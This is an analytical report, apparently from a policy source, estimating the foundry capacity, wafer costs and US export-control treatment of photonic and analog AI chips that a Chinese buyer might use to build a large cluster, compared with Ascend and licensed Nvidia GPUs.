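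Nexchip's 90 nm process accounts for 41% of its revenue, which suggests about 57,000 wafers a month. Lightmatter's tensor cores, reportedly also made at 90 nm, would take 5% of that if Nexchip could add the optical steps. A foundry for a 28 nm control die would be harder to find. Only 16% of Nexchip's revenue comes from 55 nm and below, and Hua Hong's listed company makes nothing finer than 40 nm. Until Phase IV is running, the designer would probably have to use SMIC or the sister company that makes Hua Hong's finer chips.

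A foundry also needs time to switch products. TrendForce says a new design typically takes nearly a year to go from finished layout to mass production, so a cluster's designers would have to reserve capacity long before they knew how well their chips worked.

### What the wafers would cost

The three companies' revenue per wafer gives a range of prices. SMIC earns about $1,008 per 8-inch equivalent, or $2,270 per 300 mm wafer. Hua Hong earns $503 per 8-inch equivalent, according to 中财网's *华虹宏力量价齐升超预期 12英寸扩产加速兑现* (2026), or about $1,130 per 300 mm wafer. Nexchip's 2025 revenue was $1.58 billion, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged Nexchip*. That works out at about $950 per wafer, which would now be about $1,040 with the 10% price rise.

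| Wafers | Number | Cost at $1,000 each | Cost at $2,300 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photonic tensor cores, every die works | 18,000 | $18 million | $41 million |
| Photonic tensor cores, 50% yield | 36,000 | $36 million | $83 million |
| Analog chips | 27,000 | $27 million | $62 million |

These are prices for ordinary wafers. At these prices, the photonic cluster's wafers cost roughly two to four times as much as the GPU cluster's 1,130 logic wafers, which cost about $20 million at $17,500 each. Lightmatter's 12 nm control dies would add about $130 million at CSET's 2020 price for a 16/12 nm wafer, which is more than the optics add. Optical parts and analog memory cells need extra steps, which might double the price. Even then, the photonic tensor-core wafers would cost at most about $170 million, while 50,000 H100s cost well over $1 billion.

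A well-funded buyer could therefore overcome tight supply by paying more. Paying an extra $1,000 per wafer to displace other customers would add $36 million to the cost of the photonic cluster and $27 million to the cost of the analog cluster. Building new capacity would cost more. At Phase IV's cost of about $93,000 per wafer of monthly capacity, the share of a similar fab needed would cost about $280 million for the photonic tensor cores and about $210 million for the analog cluster, excluding any equipment for the special steps.

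## Silicon photonics and embedded-memory lines

Ordinary mature-node wafers are plentiful, but only some lines can add optical parts or analog memory cells to them. The photonic cluster's tensor cores would take about 0.03% of the world's 300 mm wafer capacity, but roughly a sixth to a half of the photonics output of Tower Semiconductor, a leading Israeli foundry for these chips. Makers of optical links have already reserved much of that output. Embedded memory is easier to find, but foundries qualify it to store ones and zeros, not the finely graded values an analog chip needs.

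### From a logic line to a photonics line

A photonics line starts with silicon-on-insulator (SOI) wafers instead of standard silicon wafers. SOI wafers have a thin layer of silicon on top of about 2 micrometres of glass. The fab etches waveguides into the silicon, and the surrounding glass keeps light inside them.

The waveguides need very smooth walls, because rough ones scatter light. STMicroelectronics (2026) reports losses as low as 0.4 decibels per centimetre for the silicon waveguides on its photonics line. At that loss, 79% of the light would remain after the 25 mm length of a Lightmatter tensor core. At 2 decibels per centimetre, which is common on less refined lines, only 32% would remain, and the laser would have to be 2.5 times as powerful to compensate.

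To make modulators, the fab implants impurities into some of the waveguides, so that a voltage can change how fast light travels through them. Silicon is transparent at the wavelengths these chips use, so the detectors need another material, usually germanium. The fab grows germanium crystals on the silicon before adding the metal wiring, because the heat would damage the wiring. Later steps add glass, small heaters to tune the optics, and the structures through which light enters from a fibre.

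A mature fab already has most of the machines for this work. TrendForce's July 2026 overview, *Mass Production and Capacity Expansion Accelerate*, gives the reuse of existing 300 mm fabs, equipment and expertise as a main reason for foundries to invest in photonics. The main additions are the germanium reactor and testers that send light through the finished wafer. If germanium growth takes 20 minutes per wafer and a reactor chamber runs 600 hours a month, each chamber can process 1,800 wafers a month, so two could handle the 3,000 that the tensor cores need. Most of the difficulty is getting all the steps to work together with a good yield.

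A line that makes optical chips for data links might be unable to make Lightmatter's tensor cores without a redesign, because the cores reportedly contain analog circuits as well as optics. The heat used to grow germanium can alter nearby transistors, so many foundries make the optical and electronic chips separately and join them afterwards. TSMC's photonics platform, COUPE, stacks the two chips. GlobalFoundries' Fotonix platform can put both optics and electronics on one chip, which is closer to what Lightmatter's tensor cores need.

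### How long conversion takes

An experienced foundry needs about a year and a half to add silicon photonics to an existing fab. UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, did this at its 300 mm fab in Singapore with the Singapore chip designer SILITH. Semiconductor Today's *SILITH receives first mass-produced silicon photonics wafers from UMC’s Singapore 12-inch fab* (2026) reports that they went from development to production readiness in 18 months. A large cloud company has since tested the chips and accepted them for volume use in its own systems. UMC already knew how to process SOI wafers, so a fab without that experience would probably take longer.

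In July 2026, Tower announced that it is converting its Arai facility in Japan to 300 mm photonics, with full production readiness expected in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Evertiq's *Tower Semiconductor announces capacity expansion in Japan* (2026). Tower already has a photonics process in volume production, so most of this time will go to preparing the site, installing machines and qualifying the process there.

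TrendForce's *China's Shaanxi 8-Inch Silicon Photonics Platform Officially Comes Online* (2025) reports that a research institute in Shaanxi Province began building a 200 mm pilot line in late 2023 and brought it online in November 2025. The line cost 750 million yuan and has more than 60 main machines and systems. The institute saved some development work by adopting a 130 nm design kit (a set of rules and ready-made components) from the Belgian research centre imec.

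| Line | Starting point | Time |
|---|---|---|
| UMC, Singapore, 300 mm | Working fab with SOI experience | 18 months to production readiness |
| Tower, Arai, 300 mm | Existing facility, proven photonics process | 15 to 17 months, planned |
| Shaanxi, 200 mm | New pilot line, imec design kit | About two years |
| Suzhou, 200 mm | New production line | Nine months to first operation, planned |
| CanSemi, Guangzhou, 300 mm | Working fab, new photonics process | Still in trial production after a year |

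A line can begin operating long before customers have qualified its chips, so Suzhou's nine months are not comparable with UMC's 18. CanSemi, a foundry in Guangzhou, for example, launched its 90 nm photonics process at the end of 2024 and was still in trial production a year later.

If a Chinese foundry matched UMC's 18 months and then spent 12 months making the tensor cores, it would finish the wafers two and a half years after the decision to convert. If the largest AI site kept doubling in size every seven months, it would be about 20 times as big by then.

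### Tower's output in wafers

Photonics foundries tend to describe their growth in revenue or multiples of past output, so wafer numbers have to be estimated. Tower, which gives the most detail, expects its photonics revenue to reach an annual rate of $1.1 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, five times the 2025 total, according to Globes' *Tower hiring 150 employees in Israel* (2026). That would be nearly half of the company's revenue.

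The number of wafers this represents depends on the price per wafer, which Tower does not disclose. The table uses three assumed prices for a 200 mm wafer, the size most of Tower's fabs use. The lowest is about twice what SMIC earns for an ordinary wafer of that size. The last column compares the results with the 7,600 wafers a month required at 200 mm under the middle photonic estimate.

| Assumed price per 200 mm wafer | Tower's wafers per month, 2025 | Wafers per month, end of 2026 | Tensor cores as a share of the end-2026 rate |
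|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 9,200 | 45,800 | 17% |
| $4,000 | 4,600 | 22,900 | 33% |
| $6,000 | 3,100 | 15,300 | 50% |

At the middle price, the cluster would have needed more photonics wafers than Tower made for all its customers in 2025. The high photonic estimate, about 30,000 wafers a month at 200 mm, would exceed Tower's output even at the end of 2026. The low estimate, based on Zhou and colleagues' faster chip, is about 750 a month, or 2–5% of Tower's output. Compute density therefore matters much more here than for general mature-node capacity, where even the high estimate was a negligible share of the total.

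Tower has raised its investment plan for photonics and silicon-germanium chips to $920 million, Converge Digest reports, and aims to ship more than five times as many photonics wafers as it did in late 2025. It expected to finish installing and qualifying the machines by the end of 2026 and to start wafers at the full rate in 2027. In July it announced the additional expansion in Japan and raised its 2028 revenue target from $2.8 billion to $3.6 billion, according to Globes' *Tower Semiconductor set for major expansion in Japan*.

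These figures also give a rough cost for new photonics capacity. Tower's annual photonics revenue would rise by about $880 million between 2025 and the end of 2026, or about one dollar of added annual revenue for every dollar of planned investment. At $4,000 per wafer, the cluster's 91,000 wafers of 200 mm would be worth $364 million, so a foundry might have to invest nearly $400 million to make them in a year. That is more than the $280 million estimated for an equivalent share of an ordinary new fab, but would not deter a buyer willing to spend over $1 billion on GPUs.

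### Other foundries outside China

STMicroelectronics, a French-Italian chipmaker, began high-volume production of photonic chips on 300 mm wafers in March 2026 and plans to more than quadruple output by 2027. It is also developing a version with vertical electrical connections through the silicon, which would make it easier to stack optics and electronics, as Lightmatter does.

GlobalFoundries bought Advanced Micro Foundry, a photonics foundry in Singapore, in 2025. TSMC's COUPE has entered mass production, and UMC delivered its first mass-produced photonics wafers in July 2026. UMC plans to open its own 300 mm platform in 2027, so customers can develop products on it without using SILITH's design. TrendForce's July overview covers all these projects but gives no wafer capacity for any of them.

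Europe is also adding smaller lines. MERICS reports that the Belgian start-up Thema Foundries plans to turn a former power-chip fab into a photonics fab, and that the Netherlands is building a pilot line. These lines could help designers make test chips, but a cluster needs tens of thousands of wafers.

### Why optical links take the wafers

Most of the new capacity already has customers. Tower Semiconductor (2026) announced in May that its largest photonics customers had signed contracts worth $1.3 billion for 2027 and had paid $290 million in advance to reserve capacity. That $1.3 billion is 18% more than a year of photonics sales at the rate Tower expects for the end of 2026, so the contracts cover all of that output and part of what Tower adds in 2027.

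Customers have committed to buy even more in 2028, with further advance payments due by January 2027. By November, Tower was extending contracts through 2029. STMicroelectronics says long-term customer reservations fully support its expansion too. A company that wanted thousands of photonics wafers a month in 2027 would have to pay existing customers to give up reserved capacity or help finance another line.

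The link makers can probably afford to pay more for wafers. A 200 mm wafer holds 66 Lightmatter tensor cores, of which about 33 would work, enough for eight processors that together match about half an H100 at 16 bits. The same wafer could hold about 565 optical chips of 50 mm², a plausible size for a fast data link. If 80% of them work and each GPU needs four links, they could connect about 110 GPUs.

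This comparison leaves out the lasers, electronics and packaging that both products need, and a buyer without access to GPUs would value the tensor cores more highly. But the gap is wide enough that even a Chinese buyer might do better to use photonics wafers to connect domestic electronic chips.

Demand for optical links is likely to keep growing. In STMicroelectronics' announcement, the market research firm LightCounting forecasts that sales of pluggable optical modules will grow from $15.5 billion in 2025 to over $34 billion in 2030. It expects the share of transceivers with silicon photonic modulators to rise from 43% to 76% over the same period. If silicon photonics' share of sales follows its share of transceivers, sales of silicon photonic modules would almost quadruple.

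### Production lines in China

CanSemi's 300 mm line is the most relevant Chinese capacity. TrendForce reports that the company has completed a photonics line covering 90 to 65 nm and plans to move to 45 nm. That range would suit Lightmatter's tensor cores, although CanSemi would still need to combine optics and transistors on one wafer.

GF Securities (2025), the broker sponsoring CanSemi's share listing, puts the planned capacity of CanSemi's two fabs at 80,000 wafers a month. That capacity covers display, power, sensor and other chips as well as photonics. The tensor cores would need less than 4% of the total. A third fab would add 40,000 wafers a month.

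CanSemi had a lot of spare capacity in 2025. Its revenue of 1.05 billion yuan in the first half of the year implies output of roughly 24,000 wafers a month, at about $1,000 per wafer, a typical price for a Chinese mature-node foundry. It lost 2.25 billion yuan in 2024, so it has had more reason than SMIC or Hua Hong to accept an unusual order. Rising demand in 2026 may have filled some of the spare capacity.

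CanSemi planned to raise 7.5 billion yuan from its listing, including 3.5 billion for its second fab and 2.5 billion for developing specialised processes. It cleared its listing review in June 2026, according to Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies speed up IPOs in 2026* (2026). GF Securities describes demand for photonics foundry capacity in China as urgent, which suggests that CanSemi would have other customers for a working line.

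Suzhou Xingyue Photonics began building a 200 mm production line at 90 nm in March 2026. GMT8 Press' *The country's first 8-inch production line for silicon-based photonic chips* (2026) reports that the first phase will cost 1.2 billion yuan, or about $170 million, and should operate by the end of the year. At Nexchip Phase IV's cost per unit of wafer area, that would buy capacity for about 4,000 wafers a month. Older or second-hand machines could provide more capacity for the same money. If this estimate is right, two such lines could supply the 7,600 wafers a month that the tensor cores need, but only if they made nothing else, and the company intends to make chips for 1.6- and 3.2-terabit optical modules.

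XPHOR, a Shanghai photonics company, applied to raise 2.43 billion yuan through a share sale. Global Times reports that the money will pay for research, a development centre, working capital and more capacity to make photonic chips for AI data centres. The plan cannot be converted into a number of wafers, and a chip company can expand output by buying more wafers from a foundry instead of building a line.

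Pilot lines in Wuhan, Beijing, Shanghai and Chongqing, like the one in Shaanxi, offer small production runs that help designers find faults before committing to a large order. According to TrendForce, Chinese companies still trail the leaders in high-end photonic chips, in packaging optics with electronics, and in advanced materials. A copy of an established data-link chip would be an easier first product for these lines than a tensor core 25 mm long.

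### The CHIPX lithium niobate line

CHIPX, Shanghai Jiao Tong University's photonic chip centre, completed a line for thin-film lithium niobate in June 2025. MERICS puts its capacity at 12,000 six-inch wafers a year, more than that of similar European lines, but classes it as a research line.

A six-inch (150 mm) wafer would hold about 33 dies the size of Lightmatter's tensor cores. A year's output from CHIPX's line would hold about 390,000, an eighth of the 3.02 million the cluster needs. At a 50% yield, the working dies would meet about one-fifteenth of that need. This is only a comparison of scale, because Lightmatter's dies are silicon and CHIPX's line processes a different material.

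The line would be more directly useful for Zhou and colleagues' design, which uses lithium niobate transmitters. A cluster of these chips needs about 34 million transmitters, so CHIPX would have to get 2,900 working ones from each wafer to make them all in a year. Each transmitter could then take up about 6 mm² if they all worked, or 3 mm² at a 50% yield. This is feasible in principle, because a lithium niobate modulator is typically several millimetres long but only a fraction of a millimetre wide. However, the research line would have to run at full capacity for a year with a reasonable yield, and CHIPX's director, Jin Xianmin, has acknowledged that workarounds lowered the line's yield.

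### Foundries with embedded memory

The steps needed to add memory cells to a logic process depend on the type of cell. Flash stores charge on a piece of silicon surrounded by insulation, so the fab has to build it alongside the transistors. The fab also has to add larger transistors to handle the high programming voltage, and together these changes can require ten or more extra patterning steps. Resistive and phase-change cells sit between the metal layers above the transistors. A fab can often add them with only a few extra patterning steps and without changing the transistors, but it needs equipment to deposit the new materials.

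Flash becomes hard to combine with logic below 28 nm, which has encouraged foundries to offer newer types of memory. TSMC makes resistive memory at 40, 28 and 22 nm, and STMicroelectronics uses phase-change memory in 28 nm chips for cars. UMC offers embedded flash at 40 nm. Mythic's 40 nm analog chip reportedly came from a flash line in Japan that UMC now owns.

In China, SMIC and Hua Hong have long made embedded flash for bank cards and microcontrollers. SMIC's processes include flash at 55 and 40 nm, and it made 40 nm resistive-memory samples for the American company Crossbar in 2017. The Shanghai start-up InnoStar set up a pilot line for resistive memory at 28 and 22 nm in 2022. CanSemi lists embedded non-volatile memory among its processes, which range from 180 to 55 nm. GF Securities reports that CanSemi plans to invest in chips that compute inside memory, but does not specify the kind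 of cell or the number of wafers.

Embedded memory brought in about a quarter of Hua Hong's revenue in 2025. If it took a similar share of the company's 195,000 wafers a month, about 49,000 carried embedded memory. The analog cluster's 2,240 wafers would be less than 5% of that. However, most of Hua Hong's embedded-memory wafers use processes coarser than Mythic's 40 nm, so only a small part of this capacity could make Mythic's design unchanged. Moving the design to a coarser node would enlarge its digital circuits and require more wafers.

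Embedded-memory capacity is less scarce than photonics capacity. China has had large customers for embedded memory for many years, and building the analog cluster in the middle estimate would not require a new fab.

### Qualifying cells for analog weights

A foundry qualifies a memory process by showing that the cells can be rewritten many thousands of times and still keep their data for years, often at high temperature. A digital cell passes if the reading circuit can still tell a one from a zero, but an analog weight has to stay much closer to its original value.

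Suppose a cell's range is divided into evenly spaced levels, with *b* bits per weight. The value can move by at most half the distance between two levels before it becomes closer to the wrong one:

largest tolerable shift = 1 / (2 × (2^*b* − 1))

A cell storing one bit can drift by up to 50% of its full range before it is misread, compared with 3.3% for four bits and 0.2% for eight. A cell that drifts by 10% would therefore work well as a one-bit digital cell but poorly as a 4-bit weight.

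Neural networks can tolerate more error than this formula implies, because small random errors partly cancel when a chip adds up hundreds of products. Some cells can be at the wrong level if the average error is small. But errors in the same direction do not cancel, and drift often causes such errors. A designer needs to know how the values of millions of cells spread out over time and at different temperatures, which a digital pass rate does not measure.

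Flash has the best commercial record for this use. Mythic has sold chips that store analog weights in flash, and the Chinese company Witinmem has sold a small chip of this kind for earphones and similar devices since 2022. These products show that a commercial line can make suitable cells, but not that every embedded-flash process will work, because performance also depends on how the designers write, read and correct the cells.

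The evidence for the newer cells is weaker. The phase-change cells in HERMES came from IBM's own laboratory, and Peking University's resistive-memory chip, though made with a commercial process, holds far fewer values than a language model does. To offer an analog version, a foundry that already sells digital resistive memory would have to measure many wafers and probably tighten its process, but it would not have to rebuild its line. The chip designer would have to develop circuits to correct the remaining variation.

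### Lightmatter's and Lightelligence's plans

The two companies with the most advanced photonic processors are putting much of their effort into links. Lightmatter, whose business is now connecting chips, says photonic processors may begin as specialised accelerators beside electronic ones, as GPUs did beside CPUs. Its main product is therefore more likely to compete for photonics wafers than to create a large new market for tensor cores.

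Lightelligence has also shifted from optical computing to links. In 2023, all its revenue came from optical computing, mostly from development services for other organisations. By 2025, links brought in 79% of its 106 million yuan in revenue. Computing brought in 22 million yuan (about $3 million), more than half of it from a research institution in Shanghai that bought equipment for AI infrastructure.

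The company intends its computing cards to handle matrix multiplication, not to replace GPUs. GPUs or other electronic chips would still do the control, general computing and non-linear steps. This is a more modest aim than building a cluster whose arithmetic is almost entirely photonic.

Lightelligence has also had to change manufacturers. A foundry in Hsinchu, Taiwan, delivered the first PACE 2 wafers in June 2024, but the company had been looking for alternatives since April 2023. By March 2025 it had decided to switch, and it has moved later designs to mainland Chinese foundries. The company says the new foundries match the old one's performance and can make all the products it is developing, though the change may require extra test runs.

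Lightelligence's next processor, PACE 3, is meant to run large language models on a 256 × 256 optical grid. The company planned to send the first design for manufacture in the first half of 2026 and deliver engineering samples a year later. It names manufacturing yield as one of the main obstacles to volume production. It expects links to drive sales for about two years and PACE 3 to reach wider commercial use in the three to five years after that.

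The company's Hong Kong listing in April 2026 raised HK$2.38 billion after expenses, according to TrendForce's *World’s First AI Silicon Photonics Chip Listed Company Officially Goes Public* (2026). About 70% will fund research and development over five years, split evenly between links and computing. Computing would receive about HK$830 million ($107 million), less than a third of the investment estimated above for the cluster's photonics capacity.

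Lightelligence expects optical and electronic computing to coexist on a large scale only after about 2035. The company is seeking investors, so it has little reason to exaggerate how far away its main technology is. The market research firm Frost & Sullivan similarly forecasts that optical chips will grow from less than 0.5% of China's AI inference chips in 2025 to 20% in 2040.

Its nearer-term forecast is for all optical-computing sales in China to reach 1.46 billion yuan (about $210 million) in 2030, which is too little to pay for a benchmark cluster. That comes to less than $300 for each of the 755,000 Lightmatter processors the cluster needs. At the higher of the ordinary wafer prices, the tensor-core and control-die wafers alone would use up the whole sum.

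## What the export rules cover

US export rules would allow a Chinese company to build most of a photonic or analog cluster at home. They would restrict its access to FinFET control dies from foreign foundries and to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a bill in Congress would also restrict some of the machines that make 28 and 40 nm wafers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, applies separate controls to finished chips, foundries that work for Chinese designers, and tools for Chinese factories.

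| What BIS controls | Main official text | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips and HBM | October 2023 for chips, December 2024 for HBM | January 2026 (licensing policy) and 19 November 2026 (countries) |
| Foundries and packaging companies | January 2025 | 19 November 2026 (fewer exemptions) |
| Chipmaking tools | October 2022, extended in December 2024 | Wider ban before Congress in 2026 |

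### How BIS measures a chip

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × *M* × *b*

*M* is the peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions, and *b* is the number of bits in the larger input. Since 2 × *M* is the chip's dense TOPS figure, the H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. A chip's performance density is its TPP divided by its "applicable die area."

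A data-centre chip needs a licence for export to China if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. These thresholds appear in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A lower tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres need a licence only if their TPP is at least 4,800.

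The two tiers date from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS changed several related rules in November 2026, but the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists no changes to these thresholds.

The density test makes it harder to get around the 4,800 TPP limit by using more chips. Without it, a buyer could replace each H100 with four smaller chips, each with a TPP of 4,700. Under the density test, a chip with that TPP avoids both tiers only if it contains more than 2,900 mm² of FinFET silicon, over three times as much as an H100. The buyer can still use many chips, but they must be large and expensive.

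### Where photonic and analog chips fall

Lightmatter's processor is well below the thresholds:

65.5 × 16 = 1,048

A chip with that TPP is outside the control at any density. The processor's density is also low, at about 0.7, because BIS counts the full area of logic dies made with non-planar transistors, and the two 12 nm control dies have an estimated area of about 1,600 mm². If the tensor cores are 90 nm chips, they add to the TPP but not to the counted area.

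The table applies the same test to other processors. It uses each chip's highest advertised speed, as BIS does.

| Processor | TPP | FinFET area (mm²) | Density | Licence for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | Needed |
| V100 | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | Not needed |
| Lightmatter | 1,048 | About 1,600 | 0.7 | Not needed |
| HERMES, fast mode | 505 | 144 | 3.5 | Not needed |
| Mythic M1076 | 200 | 0 | Undefined | Not needed |
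| ADEPT (simulated) | 2,620 | 0 | Undefined | Unclear |
| Zhou and colleagues' grid at 1,000 TOPS and 6 bits | 6,000 | Unknown | Unknown | Needed, if optical units count |

A chip made entirely with flat transistors has an applicable die area of zero, so calculating its density means dividing by zero. BIS's definition doesn't cover this case. BIS could argue that the density tests still apply, but an exporter could argue that they don't, which would let a 28 nm chip reach a TPP of almost 4,800, or 30% of an H100's, without a licence.

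It is also unclear how the rule applies to photonic processors. BIS lists in-memory processors, GPUs and neural processors by name, but not photonic ones. The control covers chips with "one or more digital processing units", which might exclude an optical die sold on its own. But a complete processor like Lightmatter's has digital units in its control dies, and BIS adds up the TPP of all the processing units on a chip, so the optical multiplications would probably count.

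Bit length is also an awkward measure for analog hardware because BIS uses the length of the inputs rather than the accuracy of the result. A processor advertised as 16-bit therefore has twice the TPP of one advertised as 8-bit at the same speed, even if noise limits both to the same accuracy.

Photonic chips could soon become fast enough to lose the exemption. Lightmatter's processor would reach a TPP of 4,800 if it became 4.6 times as fast. Four of the 512 × 512 dies that its team considers possible would have a combined TPP of about 16,800, more than an H100's.

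These thresholds matter little for a cluster built in China from Chinese chips, because BIS has few practical ways to stop a Chinese fab from delivering chips to a Chinese data centre. BIS does claim authority over some foreign-made chips that depend on US technology, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule kept the worldwide reach of that claim.

### High-bandwidth memory

BIS controls HBM by bandwidth per unit of area, with a limit of 2 GB per second per square millimetre. Each H100 memory stack delivers 670 GB per second from roughly 110 mm², or about 6 GB per second per square millimetre. A GDDR6 chip delivers 64 GB per second from a package of about 168 mm², or about 0.4 GB per second per square millimetre. The ordinary memory that would suit Lightmatter's slow processors is therefore far below the limit, but a photonic chip fast enough to need HBM would face the same HBM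 shortage as a Chinese GPU.

The HBM control excludes memory packaged with a processor if the package is mainly for processing. BIS judges such a package by its TPP instead. A Chinese company that gets a licence for an Nvidia GPU therefore also gets HBM that it couldn't easily buy separately.

### Control dies from a foreign foundry

Unlike the finished-chip rule, the foundry rule covers the 12 nm control dies in Lightmatter's photonic processor. BIS introduced the rule in January 2025 because a foundry may not know what a customer's chip is for (BIS, 2025). Foundries and packaging companies must presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a restricted data-centre chip. The presumption does not apply to 28 nm logic.

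The original rule gave the foundry three ways to overcome the presumption. It could rely on a datasheet from a designer that BIS had approved or authorised. It could also package the chip itself outside China and confirm that the package had fewer than 30 billion transistors, or an approved packaging company could do the same. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

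BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted these options from 19 November. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reported that both transistor-count options are now closed to designers based or headquartered in China, Russia and other listed countries, and to designers from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from setting up firms in Southeast Asia and splitting an AI chip into parts that each stay under the limit.

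Lightmatter's package has 50 billion transistors, so a Chinese copy would have exceeded the transistor limit anyway. But a designer could have stayed under the limit by using one control die of 25 billion transistors per package. Since November, that designer has needed BIS approval or an export licence. A datasheet showing a TPP of 1,048 would not help, because the foundry can rely only on a datasheet from an approved or authorised designer, and a company with a Chinese parent cannot be authorised.

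Companies from Taiwan and many US allies have had an easier route, but it is narrowing. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gives them until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval. After that date, a designer counts as authorised for only 180 days after applying.

A Chinese photonics company could instead use FinFET lines in China. The OECD's count of Chinese advanced logic capacity converts to at most 173,000 wafers (300 mm) a month, so the 2,800 a month for the control dies would take at least 1.6% of it. The control dies would compete for that capacity with phone chips and China's own AI processors. The company could also redesign the control logic for 28 nm. This would take more wafers but avoid the foundry rule, so a Taiwanese foundry could make the dies unless another restriction applied to the customer.

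### Tools for Chinese factories

BIS restricts chipmaking tools mainly according to what the receiving factory makes. BIS (2024) tightened the controls to make it harder for China to produce "advanced-node" chips, which for logic means 16/14 nm or below. Part of the rule applies to equipment for certain listed companies, and part to equipment for any Chinese facility that makes advanced logic or DRAM (BIS official slides, *Updates Semiconductor Controls*).

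A factory that makes only 90 nm photonics or 28 nm logic is outside the second group. If a company makes chips on both old and new processes, two of its buildings can count as a single facility, according to the slides, so an optical line close to a FinFET line might lose access to tools that it could buy if it were elsewhere.

Other countries' controls have a similar focus. TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* explains that the Netherlands bans exports of EUV machines to China and requires licences for some of the better immersion machines. Immersion machines put water between the lens and the wafer so that the same deep ultraviolet (DUV) light can print finer patterns. Japan has controlled 23 categories of advanced chipmaking equipment since July 2023.

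The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would go much further by prohibiting sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China, including for older chips. It would also restrict equipment, servicing and technical support for every fab run by SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, according to Baumgartner's office (*Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*). An amendment removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, Tom's Hardware reports (*Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*). US allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before Washington extended its own rules to their companies' products. TrendForce reported that neither the House nor the Senate version had completed a floor vote.

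The bill would do least to stop the optical part of a photonic cluster. Fabs generally use immersion machines at 45 nm and below, so the ban would cover new lines for Mythic's 40 nm analog chips and for 28 nm control logic, and would make it harder to expand fabs like Nexchip's Phase IV. But lines at 90 and 65 nm use older "dry" machines, which easily print waveguides 400 nm wide. CanSemi and Suzhou Xingyue, which have the most relevant photonics lines, are also not among the five named companies.

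### Ascend systems and licensed GPUs

A Chinese company with money for a photonic cluster could spend it on electronic AI chips instead. The leading domestic option is Huawei's Ascend series. The 910C, from 2025, performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so about 63,000 would match the benchmark's peak. Huawei reportedly planned to make around 600,000 of them in 2026, enough for more than nine such clusters. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia is already larger than the benchmark.

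Ascend also uses scarce wafers more efficiently. A 910C contains two dies of about 665 mm² each. At an assumed yield of 50%, 63,000 chips would take about 3,200 wafers, or 260 wafer starts a month for a year. The control dies for Lightmatter's processors would need ten times as many FinFET wafers, although at 12 nm, a coarser process than Ascend's.

The other option is to import Nvidia chips under licence. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. These include the H200, which has the same peak throughput as the H100 but more and faster memory. Shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of its shipments to US customers. The exporter must also show that US buyers will not have to wait, and an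 American laboratory must test the chips.

These conditions raise the price. Only exports from the United States qualify for the easier review, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the country first. They would presumably incur a 25% import duty on entry, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* reports that Chinese buyers ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. The benchmark would equal only 2.5% of those orders. But Introl sells data-centre services, and its figure counts orders rather than deliveries. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said China was "rejecting" the H200. The reported orders therefore can't be used as an import total.

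The table compares approximate costs for the benchmark's 49.5 million TOPS at 16 bits.

| Source | What the cost includes | Cost of cluster | Cost per TOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Complete systems at a reported $8 million for 384 chips | $1.3 billion | $27 |
| Licensed Nvidia H200 | Chips and 25% duty, using Introl's figures | $1.6–1.9 billion | $32–38 |
| Lightmatter's design | Wafers and lasers only | $210–360 million | $4–7 |
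| Mythic's design | Wafers only | $27–124 million | $0.50–2.50 |

The last two rows leave out memory, packaging, servers, software, development and profit, so they aren't prices. Those items account for most of what an AI chip costs. Logic wafers for 50,000 H100s cost about $20 million, or $0.40 per TOPS, while the finished GPUs cost well over $1 billion.

The gap narrows further when costs are compared by usable throughput. If Lightmatter's processors match the H100 only on 8-bit work and sustain half as large a share of their peak performance, their wafers and lasers would cost $17–29 per TOPS, about as much as a complete Ascend system. Mythic's design looks cheaper, but nobody has shown the M1076 running a large language model.

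Ascend is therefore probably the cheapest source that a Chinese company can order from at this scale. The H200 could be cheaper even after the duty if Ascend chips achieve a much smaller share of their peak performance than H200s do. The H200 price in the table leaves out servers and networking, so Ascend's utilisation would have to be well below 85% of the H200's for that to happen. Ascend also uses more electricity. A cluster of 165 systems with 384 chips each draws about 92 MW before cooling, compared with 67 MW for the H100 cluster. That gap is still smaller than the one between Lightmatter's present servers and the H100 cluster.

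Renting GPUs abroad has become harder for Chinese companies. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre serving Chinese-headquartered companies if the total TPP exceeds 12 million. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and the benchmark is 66 times as large. The limit applies only to controlled chips, so it would not cover a foreign data centre full of Lightmatter's current processors. No such data centre exists, but the tighter limit gives Chinese companies another reason to look for alternatives.

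### The case for acting now

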